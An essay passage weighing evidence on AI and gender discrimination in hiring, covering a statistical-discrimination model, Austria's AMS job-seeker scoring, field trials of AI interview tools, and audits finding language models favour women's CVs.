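Carmo cites UN Women's finding of gender bias in 44 per cent of 133 AI systems to show that the problem is widespread. This is probably the most quoted statistic on the subject, but it doesn't measure how common gender bias is in AI.

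Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi, of the Berkeley research centre behind the figure, published it in 2021 in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (SSIR). They had collected publicly available instances of bias in AI systems, which they describe as "around 133 biased systems across industries from 1988 to present day". The collection included only systems in which someone had already reported some kind of bias. Fifty-nine of the 133 systems (44.2 per cent) showed gender bias, and 34 (25.7 per cent) showed both gender and racial bias.

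The 44 per cent is therefore the share of known bias cases that involved gender, not the share of all AI systems that show gender bias. That share could be lower or higher, and this collection can't be used to estimate it.

Later retellings have been less accurate. Business Standard's *AI's Missing Inclusivity* (2026) attributed the figure to a "UN Women study of 133 generative AI systems". UN Women didn't do the study, and the collection dates from the year before ChatGPT's release and includes systems from as far back as 1988. In its breakdown by type of harm, the original article says that 61.5 per cent of the 59 systems allocated resources or opportunities unfairly, but no whole number out of 59 gives that percentage. All the percentages in the breakdown would fit a total of 117.

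Carmo also reports that language models gave sexist or misogynistic replies about one time in five when researchers had them complete a sentence that began with a person's gender. Carmo doesn't name the models, and such results vary considerably from one generation of models to the next. The case for entrenchment is stronger if it doesn't depend on how many systems are biased.

### How an accurate model can preserve a gap

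The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published such an argument in 1993, in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* Their model has human employers and two equally able groups of applicants. Beyond that, it assumes only that employers can't see directly whether an applicant has the right training, and that people decide whether to train based on what they expect to gain from it.

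Suppose men and women apply for a good job, worth 1 to whoever gets it. Training costs each person between 0 and 1, and in both groups the costs are spread evenly over that range. Employers give every applicant a test. A trained applicant gets an unclear result 60 per cent of the time and otherwise passes clearly. An untrained applicant gets an unclear result 20 per cent of the time and otherwise fails clearly. An employer loses three times as much from a bad hire as it gains from a good one.

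Employers will hire everyone who passes clearly and no one who fails clearly, so the only real decision concerns the unclear results. Let p be the share of a group that has trained. Trained people with unclear results then make up 0.6p of the group, and untrained people with unclear results make up 0.2(1 − p). It pays to hire them if

$$0.6p \ge 3 \times 0.2(1-p)$$

which simplifies to p ≥ 0.5. Employers accept unclear results from a group only if at least half of it has trained.

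Applicants respond to that policy. If employers accept unclear results from men, a trained man always gets the job and an untrained man gets it 20 per cent of the time. Training raises a man's chance by 0.8, so the 80 per cent of men whose training costs less than that will train. If employers reject unclear results from women, a trained woman gets the job 40 per cent of the time and an untrained woman never does. Training raises a woman's chance by only 0.4, so only 40 per cent of women train. More than half of men and fewer than half of women train, so employers are right about both groups.

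| Out of 100 applicants | Men (employers accept unclear results) | Women (employers reject unclear results) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 80 | 40 |
| Clear passes | 32 | 16 |
| Unclear results, trained | 48 | 24 |
| Unclear results, untrained | 4 | 12 |
| Clear fails | 16 | 48 |
| Hired | 84 | 16 |

Both situations are stable. If 45 per cent of women happened to train one year, employers would still reject their unclear results, and the next year the share would fall back to 40 per cent. The share would have to pass 50 per cent for women to leave the worse position. Nothing about women put them there, and if employers had started with the opposite beliefs, the columns would be swapped.

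An AI system that learns from these records would estimate that 92 per cent of men with unclear results had trained (48 of 52), compared with 67 per cent of women (24 of 36). Hiring is worthwhile only when at least three in four have trained, so the system recommends the man with an unclear result and rejects the woman with the same result. Its estimates are correct, so an accuracy check would find nothing wrong, and next year's records would confirm them. Yet 40 in every 100 women, those whose training costs between 0.4 and 0.8, don't train but would have done so as men. Employers lose too. Counting a good hire as 1 and a bad hire as −3, they gain 68 from every 100 men and only 16 from every 100 women.

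An audit experiment would immediately show that this system practises statistical discrimination. In this case, that is also direct discrimination under the European Union's Directive, no matter how accurate the averages are.

In this example, hiding the applicant's sex would solve the problem. If half the applicants are women, 60 per cent of the combined group has trained, so employers accept every unclear result. Training then becomes worth 0.8 to women as well, and the share of women who train rises to 80 per cent. But hiding sex fails if the system can infer it from other details, such as the sports on a CV. It also fails if women make up more than three-quarters of the applicants, because less than half of the combined group would then have trained.

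Coate and Loury, who were mainly interested in hiring quotas, concluded that a quota can break the cycle by showing employers that their beliefs are out of date. But it can also leave those beliefs in place if employers fill it by lowering the standard for the disadvantaged group so far that its members gain little from training.

The model shows that an accurate system can still perpetuate a gap between women and men, so accuracy alone doesn't refute the claim that AI entrenches discrimination. The model doesn't measure how much of today's occupational segregation arises this way. That depends on whether women and girls know how employers will treat them and choose their training accordingly, which is an empirical question.

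### Many employers, one model

Human prejudice produces the same trap, so critics of AI need a reason to think that software makes it worse, and they usually cite scale. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, repeats a warning from the research group AlgorithmWatch and others that algorithms can replicate prejudice "at scale" while appearing scientific. Hundreds of firms may buy the same screening program, so its bias can spread further than that of a manager at one firm.

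Suppose that recruiters wrongly reject 30 per cent of qualified men and 40 per cent of qualified women, and that each applicant tries ten employers. If the recruiters err independently, the chance of being rejected by all ten is about one in 10,000 for a qualified woman and six in a million for a qualified man, so nearly everyone who is qualified gets at least one offer. If all ten employers use one model that gives the same answer each time, 40 per cent of qualified women and 30 per cent of qualified men get no offers. Each employer's error rates are the same in both cases, but with the shared model, a wrong rejection excludes the applicant from the occupation instead of losing them one offer.

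Real markets lie between the two cases. Human recruiters share stereotypes, so their errors aren't independent. Firms that buy the same program may set different pass marks or give it different job descriptions, and a language model can give different answers to the same request. The calculation shows what full standardisation would do, but it doesn't measure how close employers have come to it.

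Scale also matters in the Coate and Loury example. Suppose that each applicant meets one employer at random, and that a share q of employers accepts unclear results from women even though it loses them money. Training is then worth 0.4 + 0.4q to a woman. Once q reaches a quarter, half of women train, and it becomes profitable for every other employer to accept unclear results from women too. A minority of employers can therefore change how the whole market treats women. If all employers rent the same model, there is no such minority. But whoever controls that model could close the gap by changing one rule, which is why supporters of AI in hiring also cite scale in its favor.

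### Austria's scoring of job seekers

The Austrian public employment service, the AMS, came close to putting such a system into compulsory use across a whole country. It began developing the system, later named AMAS, in 2016 and started a pilot in late 2018. Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reconstructed the design from official documents. A statistical formula estimated each person's chance of finding work and placed them in one of three groups:

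- Group A had more than a 66 per cent chance of at least three months' work within the next seven months, and would get less support because its members would probably manage alone.
- Group C had less than a 25 per cent chance of at least six months' work within two years, and would also get less, since the AMS had found that expensive programmes did little for such people.
- Group B was everyone else, and would get the most.

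The formula added up points for age, education, health, work history and other traits. In the published example, being female lowered the total by 0.14. Care duties also counted, but only for women. The head of the AMS defended this by saying that care duties had hardly any observed effect on men's job prospects. More generally, the AMS said the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

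The deduction was small, and its effect depended on which group boundary a woman was near. In a logistic regression, a coefficient of −0.14 multiplies a person's odds by about 0.87. If a man had a 67 per cent chance of finding work, an otherwise identical woman would have about 64 per cent. He would be in group A and she would be in group B, where she would get more help. The AMS used a separate formula for the bottom boundary. If that formula had the same deduction, a man at 27 per cent would stay in group B, while an otherwise identical woman, at 24 per cent, would fall into group C.

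As the Coate and Loury example shows, the "harsh reality" defence addresses the charge that the system was wrong about women, but not the charge that it would keep them where they were. A lower chance of finding work also doesn't imply that someone should get less help. An employment service could equally treat it as a reason to spend more, and the AMS chose its rule about group C when the data didn't require it. Green's question about what happens to low scorers matters more here than the 0.14.

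Allhutter and colleagues feared a feedback loop. People in group C would get less support and find less work, and their results would enter the data for the next version, which would rate similar people even lower. But they also noted that the loop might be weak, because advisers could overrule the score and a policy of equal funding for men and women offered some protection, though the AMS had recently dropped that policy.

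Kayser-Bril put the legal objection to the AMS. Catherine Barnard, a specialist in discrimination law at Cambridge, thought the system likely to breach the Directive on equal treatment, and said the advisers' discretion "would be no defense". Johannes Kopf of the AMS board replied that the service had committed half its resources to women and that women were underrepresented in group C. If that was right, the deduction had not pushed women as a whole into group C, but this would not help an individual woman who was placed there because of her sex.

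For years nobody outside the AMS could check the formula against real people. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues were the first to do so, in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2025). They rebuilt the version for young adults from its published points and applied it to survey and employment records of 678 job seekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014. They reserved 30 per cent of this sample, about 200 people, for the final test.

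The formula misclassified about a third of the test group, and half of the people it rated as having a high chance of finding work didn't find any. Only about a third of the group found work, so rating nobody's chances as high would have been about as accurate.

The measures that Achterhold and colleagues report imply that the formula put about 21 per cent of women in the high-chance group, but under 2 per cent of men. Women in this sample did find work more often (roughly 39 per cent, against 30 per cent of men), but the formula greatly overstated the difference. Because it was too optimistic about women, those who needed help were more likely to miss out on it than men who needed help. Critics who looked only at the −0.14 for being female would have predicted the opposite error, but other traits evidently outweighed that deduction.

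This is weak evidence about Austria as a whole. About twenty people were in the high-chance group, all of them young and from one city, and the AMS had promised under-25s full support whatever their score. But it does show that the sign of one number is not enough to determine a system's effect on women. When the researchers trained a new formula on the same records, the gap between women and men in the high-chance group was 30 percentage points. One standard correction, giving some records more weight in training, cut the gap to 10 points and lowered accuracy from 69 to 66 per cent.

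Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, effective 1 January 2021, the day its use was to become compulsory. The authority found that the AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis for this kind of profiling. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020. The country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment three years later, and the lower court had to reconsider the case.

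On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS a second time. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the court did so because advisers could overrule the score. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, and the court found that advisers interviewed every job seeker and had to depart from the score where it was wrong. It also found that people in group C could still use 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, though not the expensive specialised training. That weakens the fear that the AMS would have abandoned them, but the specialised training may be what a woman returning to work most needs.

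The court rejected the authority's warning that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), however, Green argues that people are poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes, and that a rule requiring oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before using the system.

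Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. It also says that the judgment supports the tool's "continued use", but the tool is no longer in use. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the ban had obliged the AMS to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million, and Kopf said the service would not revive it.

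The judgments concerned data protection, so they did not settle whether deducting points for being a woman breaks equality law. The planned nationwide system also did not run long enough for anyone to observe the feedback loop its critics feared. Kopf added that an employment service starting today would probably use AI instead of the old regression formula.

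## The view that well-built AI can reduce discrimination now

People who hold the second view accept that AI systems learn stereotypes, but they think a biased program is easier to catch and correct than a biased manager. Critics of the Austrian formula, for example, could quote its exact deduction for being female because the formula was a list of numbers. Nobody could have found such a number for the advisers who assessed job seekers without it.

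### Inspecting and rerunning a decision

*Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) sets out the legal argument in detail, starting with a problem of attribution. If a firm hires few women, a court needs to know whether the cause was who applied or the rule the firm used to choose among them.

It is hard to find out what rule a person used to make a decision. A manager may lie about why he turned a woman down, or may not know. A court also can't have him judge the same application afresh with a man's name on it. A court can test a program this way if someone kept a copy. An expert changes the applicant's sex, or removes the gap in her employment, then runs the program again and checks whether the score changes.

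The people who build a program must also decide what it should predict, which facts it may use and which past cases it learns from. Suppose a company defines a good salesperson as one with high total sales last year. A woman who sold €8,000 a month but took five months of maternity leave has a total of €56,000. A man who sold €6,000 a month all year has €72,000, so the program learns to prefer people like him. A manager might use the same definition without ever stating it. In the program the definition is written down, so anyone with access to the code and data can change it to sales per month worked, retrain the program and measure how much of the gap between women and men disappears.

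In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg and colleagues write that the benefits "do not happen automatically" and depend on suitable legal requirements. They also call it naive, even dangerous, to equate "algorithmic" with "objective". In their view, the weak point is the people who choose the outcome, the inputs and the training data, so regulating algorithms would mostly mean regulating people.

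### Repair and the cost of waiting

One of the four, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019), compared two studies of racial bias in his newspaper column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*. In one, researchers sent employers matched résumés under names such as Jamal and Brendan. The other examined software that health systems used to select patients for extra care.

Mullainathan noted that the résumé study found bias on average but couldn't be used to identify which firm was at fault, and that training people out of implicit bias has a modest effect at best. The researchers in the health study, by contrast, soon had a prototype that would fix the bias, and so did the software's manufacturer. The researchers offered health systems free help with a replacement, and many accepted. Both examples concern race, and the repair worked on one program whose fault the researchers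 had already located.

The legal scholar Orly Lobel extends the case to gender and well beyond hiring. In *The equality machine* (2022), she argues that digital technology is often better than people at detecting discrimination and undermining old stereotypes. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, she says that technological development won't stop, so societies should steer it. Bodie, in *Dreams and Dystopia*, replies that Lobel has written two books in one, a hopeful book and a darker catalogue of what digital technology already does to people. Lobel's examples show what designers could build, but employers may have little reason to buy it.

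These writers all argue that an imperfect system should be compared with the human decisions it would replace. In Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, Mullainathan says that each discovery of a biased algorithm should make people worry even more about present human decisions. On this reasoning, waiting for a better system can also harm people. Suppose 1,000 qualified women a year apply to an employer whose recruiters wrongly reject 300 of them. A program on sale today would wrongly reject 250, and a better one, two years away, would wrongly reject 200. If the employer waits for the better program, it will wrongly reject 100 more women over those two years than if it buys today's program and switches later.

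This calculation assumes that today's program is better than the recruiters and that the employer will switch. If the first assumption is wrong, waiting saves women from rejection. Someone who fears self-fulfilling stereotypes, as in Coate and Loury's model, would doubt the second, because an established program also shapes the records the employer uses to judge it.

### How employers treat women and men today

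Audit experiments on real employers give the best estimate of the human baseline in hiring. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer et al., 2023) pooled 85 of them, covering 361,645 applications over 44 years. Employers used to favour men for mixed jobs and jobs associated with men, but that preference disappeared in the sample and, if anything, reversed slightly from 2009. In jobs associated with women, discrimination against men stayed about the same throughout. Both scientists and laypeople had expected more remaining bias against women than there was.

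This weakens the case for AI as a remedy for discrimination against women, at least when employers are deciding whether to reply to an application. If recruiters no longer prefer men on average, an even-handed program has little average gap to close. It might help men applying for nursing jobs more than women applying for engineering jobs. But these audits stop at the employer's first reply, so they don't measure differences in job offers, salaries or promotions.

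An average near zero can also hide a lot of discrimination. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They found no clear average difference in how often employers contacted women and men. But some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. There was a clear average gap by race, and the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Companies with more centralised recruitment had smaller racial gaps, which is consistent with the idea that a uniform procedure restrains individual prejudice.

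How much AI could reduce discrimination therefore depends on which employers adopt it. An even-handed program could do a lot of good at the companies with the largest gaps, but their managers may be the least interested in buying it.

### AI assessment of technology applicants

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, tested a commercial tool while recruiting for a real web developer job in the United States. In the winter of 2021–22 they invited all 726 people who had expressed interest, 76 per cent of them men, to answer five interview questions in writing. They told a random selection of applicants that AI would evaluate the answers and told the rest that a hiring team would, but kept everything else the same.

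When women expected human evaluators, 52 per cent completed the interview, compared with 69 per cent when they expected AI. Among men, completion fell from 60 to 48 per cent. Women made up 29 per cent of the final pool under AI and 22 per cent under human evaluation, though that difference could be due to chance. In a separate survey of people working in technology, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from a hiring team than from AI. Expecting discrimination can thus keep women out of the pool, and using AI can remove that obstacle even if nobody has checked whether the AI is fair.

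In a second experiment, 507 people from the technology industry, most with hiring experience, each rated two female and two male applicants. Evaluators who saw first names gave men 74.5 points out of 100 on average and women 71.6. When evaluators also saw the tool's score, which was about equal for men and women, the gap shrank to 1.1 points.

The published estimates don't quite establish that the AI score closed the average gap. After adjustment for applicants' characteristics, the gap changed by 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.1, so the change could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger near the top of the ranking, where hiring happens. At the 90th percentile, women went from 3.0 points behind men to 4.6 points ahead. This change of 7.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, is more than equal treatment would require.

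A third group of evaluators saw no names and no AI scores, and they rated women and men about equally. In the evaluation stage, then, hiding names worked as well as providing AI scores. Combining both experiments, Avery and colleagues estimate that AI raised the representation of women by 30 per cent at the middle of the ranking and by 160 per cent at the 90th percentile. They calculate that only a tool substantially biased against women would leave fewer of them in contention than recruitment without AI.

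### A larger trial with recorded interviews

Three of the same researchers took part in a larger trial, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026). The team advertised three technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to record answers to set questions with no interviewer present, and only 40 per cent did so. Of those asked only to confirm their interest, 85 per cent did, and of a small group invited to a live online interview, 68 per cent attended. Men were 5 percentage points more likely than women to complete the recorded interview, although men and women confirmed their interest at equal rates.

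The researchers again told some applicants that AI would judge them and others that people would. This time, what applicants were told made no clear difference to completion rates, and no format appealed more to one sex than to the other. So the most striking result of the first study, that women are more likely to apply when they expect AI to judge them, did not recur. The jobs, the tool and the format had all changed, and people's opinions of AI may also have changed between 2022 and 2024.

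The scores did favour women. Both a widely used commercial tool and a team of four professional recruiters rated the 1,019 completed interviews. Men were 59 per cent of the people interviewed, but their share of the highest scorers depended on who did the scoring:

| Shortlist | Recruiters: men (%) | AI tool: men (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 62.9 | 48.1 |
| Top tenth | 62.9 | 42.2 |

The tool's shortlists differed from the mix of applicants more than the recruiters' did, and in the opposite direction. Whether that corrects a bias or creates one depends on who would have done the job well. To investigate, Avery, Ip and colleagues checked LinkedIn a year later. Taking both scores into account, an applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 6.8 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 0.9 points for the recruiters' score.

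This is modest evidence in the tool's favour. The difference between the two figures is borderline statistically significant, and the AI score on its own explained about 2 per cent of the variation in who found a new job. Finding a job is also a rough measure of being good at one. The score predicted success about equally well within each sex, but a tool can do that and still overrate women. Ruling that out would require checking whether women and men with the same score did equally well.

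The recruiters watched or listened to the interviews, while the tool received only a written transcript. Some of the recruiters' preference for men might have disappeared if they had read transcripts instead.

### AI as the interviewer

The largest experiment, described in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), tested AI as an interviewer at a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) reports that the experiment covered 48 job postings in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and made the decisions.

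*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, reports a main comparison of 53,660 applicants. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer, so an offer rate of 10 in 100 would become about 11. They were also more likely to start work and to stay at least a month, and they were no less productive. Professional recruiters had predicted otherwise, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to consistency, because the AI agent's interviews varied less than those of many separate recruiters and so gave the people deciding on offers more comparable information.

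None of these figures compares women with men. The evidence on gender comes from a survey of participants. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that they reported gender discrimination half as often after AI interviews as after human ones. People can misjudge whether an interviewer discriminated against them, so this is mainly evidence that applicants feel more fairly treated. The trial shows that AI can improve a hiring process in which people still make the decisions, but it doesn't show that AI selects more fairly.

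### Denmark's largest job portal

The most direct evidence against the second view comes from a system in daily use. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI recommender has first shown them 100 candidates, whom they may ignore. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided the proportion of women in the database who made each list by the proportion of men who did. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a lower ratio means women were less likely to make the list.

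| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, where recruiters looked at them | 0.71 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| People whom recruiters then found by their own search | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted in those sessions | 0.85 |
| People contacted when recruiters skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |

An employer that simply contacted the AI's top candidates would have reached fewer women than the recruiters did. This may well be because the recommender learned from a period when recruiters still saw names and photographs. Jobindex hid those from recruiters in 2021. Mullainathan is right that software can be updated, but Jobindex didn't retrain the recommender at any point in the 27 months.

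Women had the best chances when AI and recruiters were combined. But recruiters decided when to look at the list, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others. The search that followed may also have found more women because the list had already supplied many of the suitable men. Since the ratios compare everyone in the database, some of the shortfall could arise because vacancies were in fields where more men work, but that can't explain why the AI did worse than recruiters on the same vacancies.

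### Who gets to inspect

Kaya and Bogers could make this comparison because Jobindex had the logs and let them publish the results. Outsiders usually can't make such comparisons. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci report that the supplier of their tool advertised it as unbiased and described extensive testing, but treated the method as a trade secret. Even as paying customers, they could examine only the tool's output.

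Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it lets employers judge whether their tools are covered. But an applicant who wanted to inspect the system that rejected her would usually have found no published audit.

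A published average can also hide disparities. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes Galdón-Clavell's audit of a partly automated public employment service, which used about 497,000 records of candidates matched to vacancies. The groups fared equally overall but not at particular salary levels and ages. A service could therefore pass a simple test for gender bias while sending women to the worse-paid vacancies.

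One half of Kleinberg and colleagues' argument is harder to apply to language models. They wrote in 2019 about programs that an employer trains on its own records to predict an outcome it has chosen. An employer that asks another company's chatbot to rank CVs has chosen neither an outcome nor the training data, and the company that made those choices may not disclose them. It is still possible to test for discrimination by rerunning an application with a different name, provided that the supplier hasn't replaced the model since.

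Results from one tool are little evidence of how another will perform. The written-interview tool of 2021–22 scored women and men about equally, the transcript tool of 2024 scored women higher, and the Danish recommender recommended fewer women than recruiters did. The trial in the Philippines involved one company, one labour market and one kind of job. An employer choosing a new system would have to test it on its own applicants and compare the results with its recruiters' decisions.

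## The view that AI training now favours women

Since 2024, a series of audits has found that hiring models favour women over men, although people who test these models for sexism mostly expect the opposite. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) tested ten language models on résumés and found seven significantly biased against men in at least one industry, with the strongest bias in healthcare. People who hold the third view conclude from results like these that AI has replaced the old discrimination against women with discrimination against men.

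On this view, AI models prefer women to equally qualified men because of post-training. Anyone can test a model for the preference by changing the name on a CV, but showing that post-training created it requires comparing the same model before and after post-training. The US government also attributes a motive to developers, saying that they build ideology into their models.

### The American order on "woke AI"

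On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order limiting which language models federal agencies may buy. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) reports that Trump said that day that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. Its definition of DEI includes discrimination by sex, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the concept of unconscious bias. A developer who balanced the numbers of male and female characters in a model's stories might therefore fall under the definition.

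The order gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, and a third asserted that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. None of them involves hiring, and the order cites no audit. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments". An unintended preference for women's CVs arguably falls outside that wording.

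The White House budget office turned the order into instructions in Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to rewrite their purchasing rules, and the memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. Vendors must supply at least a usage policy, a summary of the model and its test results, guidance for users and a way to report violations. An agency may also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, but the memo's example is a test with paired prompts on political topics. The memo doesn't require anyone to check whether a model treats male and female applicants alike. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for relying on vendors to evaluate themselves.

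The requirement has since weakened. The General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, issued a contract clause on AI that became mandatory on 19 October 2026. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed the term "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause. Contractors must still provide related documents on request, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause's critics find hard to interpret. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sent its own guidance to its purchasing officials the same month.

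### Scores, choices and callbacks

Four economists in Hong Kong carried out the first large audit, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 kinds of entry-level job, drawing work history, education and skills at random from realistic distributions. Each résumé got a name that signalled gender and race, and GPT-3.5 scored it from 0 to 100. Women scored 0.45 points higher than otherwise similar men. The gap appeared both in jobs with many women and in jobs with few.

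That average combines a gap between women and men of 0.22 points among white candidates with one of 0.68 among Black candidates. Compared with white men, white women scored 0.22 points higher, Black women 0.38 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. Much of the apparent preference for women was therefore a penalty on Black men. A general bias towards disadvantaged groups would not explain these results, because Black men scored lowest.

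A gap of half a point out of 100 can change who passes, because many scores sit close to any pass mark. If an employer accepted everyone with 80 or more, about 35 per cent of applicants would pass. White women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to pass than similar white men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely. *PNAS Nexus* published the final version of the study in 2025, which added four models, three of them from other companies. All five models scored women higher, according to the researchers' own summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025).

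Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked each model to pick the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so that neither sex could benefit from the better CV. Across 70 professions and some 30,700 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time. Every model chose women more often than men, and the models' combined choices favoured women in every profession, though the difference for carpenters could be due to chance. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced them between the sexes, the gap disappeared.

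The same models showed almost no preference when they rated one CV at a time. Women's average rating was slightly higher, but the difference was negligible and not significant for any single model. Both results make sense if gender works as a tiebreaker. If a model would give two CVs 8 out of 10, a very slight leaning can decide which one it picks when it has to choose. Another irrelevant detail, the order of the candidates, had a larger effect than gender, and the models chose whichever came first 63.5 per cent of the time. Bias is therefore a greater concern when employers use a chatbot to rank close finalists than when they use it to check each CV against a pass mark.

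The third design copies the field experiments that economists run on employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, took 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and asked 13 models whether to invite invented applicants to a phone interview, yes or no. Each model judged 48,048 pairs that differed in gender. These are some of the results:

| Model and release | Applicants invited (%) | Gap in favour of women (percentage points) |
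|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, May 2023 | 91 | −1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 25 | 5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 57 | 1.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, November 2024 | 51 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, June 2025 | 45 | 0.03 (could be chance) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | 46 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, March 2026 | 81 | −0.11 (could be chance) |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65 | 0.67 |

Ten of the 12 models released after 2023 favoured women, and the other two showed no clear gap. Most of the gaps were small, with a median of 0.63 points across all 13 models, compared with nearly 14 points in Rozado's forced choices. Claude 3 Haiku was the exception, inviting roughly 28 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men.

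Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations, from a model that favoured men to models that favour women. The evidence that the earlier generation favoured men is thin. It comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and An and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and An's team asked for a score while Gao's asked for a yes or no. In Gao's test the model also invited 91 per cent of applicants, so it did little screening. Among OpenAI's models, the preference for women later fell from 1.85 points to nothing. This may mean that the preference is fading, but the comparison also rests on one model at each date.

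### A 13 per cent advantage

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the third view, because it covers nine models that had only been pre-trained as well as 20 post-trained ones. The 177 occupations used in the study account for nearly half of American employment.

For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from government data on the skills, education and experience it requires. They made eight versions of each candidate, covering every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. A block of text near the top of each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. A model then read the job requirements and two résumés and answered "1" or "2" to choose between them. Each model made 70,800 choices.

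The two candidates in a pair always had different qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of gender from everything else. They express that effect as a log discrimination ratio:

$$\log \mathrm{DR} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{rate at which the model selects women}}{\text{rate at which it selects otherwise identical men}}\right)$$

Suppose a model compares 100 pairs that differ only in gender, and picks the woman 53 times and the man 47 times. The ratio of 53 to 47 is about 1.13, and its natural logarithm is about 0.12. Equal treatment gives a ratio of 1 and a logarithm of 0. If the model had picked the man 53 times, the logarithm would be −0.12, so equal biases in either direction are the same distance from 0.

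The post-trained models had a pooled value of 0.119, which means they selected women about 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men. All 20 models favoured women. The preference was about as strong as the effect of one more year of education, but weaker than the effect of three more months of work experience, which the models weighted much more heavily.

Wang and colleagues compared the models with human employers using a review of 169 field experiments, carried out in several countries between 2005 and 2020. Women in those experiments got 4 per cent more positive replies than men, a log ratio of 0.04. That fits the audits of real employers described earlier, in which the old preference for men had disappeared or slightly reversed. On this comparison, the models treat the sexes less equally than people do. But the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. An employer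 can reply to both applicants, so a 4 per cent advantage might mean 26 replies per 100 women and 25 per 100 men. In a forced choice, picking the woman means rejecting the man. A model that picks the woman 53 times out of 100 is only three picks from an even split, but the ratio of women to men chosen is 1.13.

Post-training doesn't help every disadvantaged group. The post-trained models selected disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others with the same qualifications, though human employers gave disabled candidates 41 per cent fewer positive replies.

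### Before and after post-training

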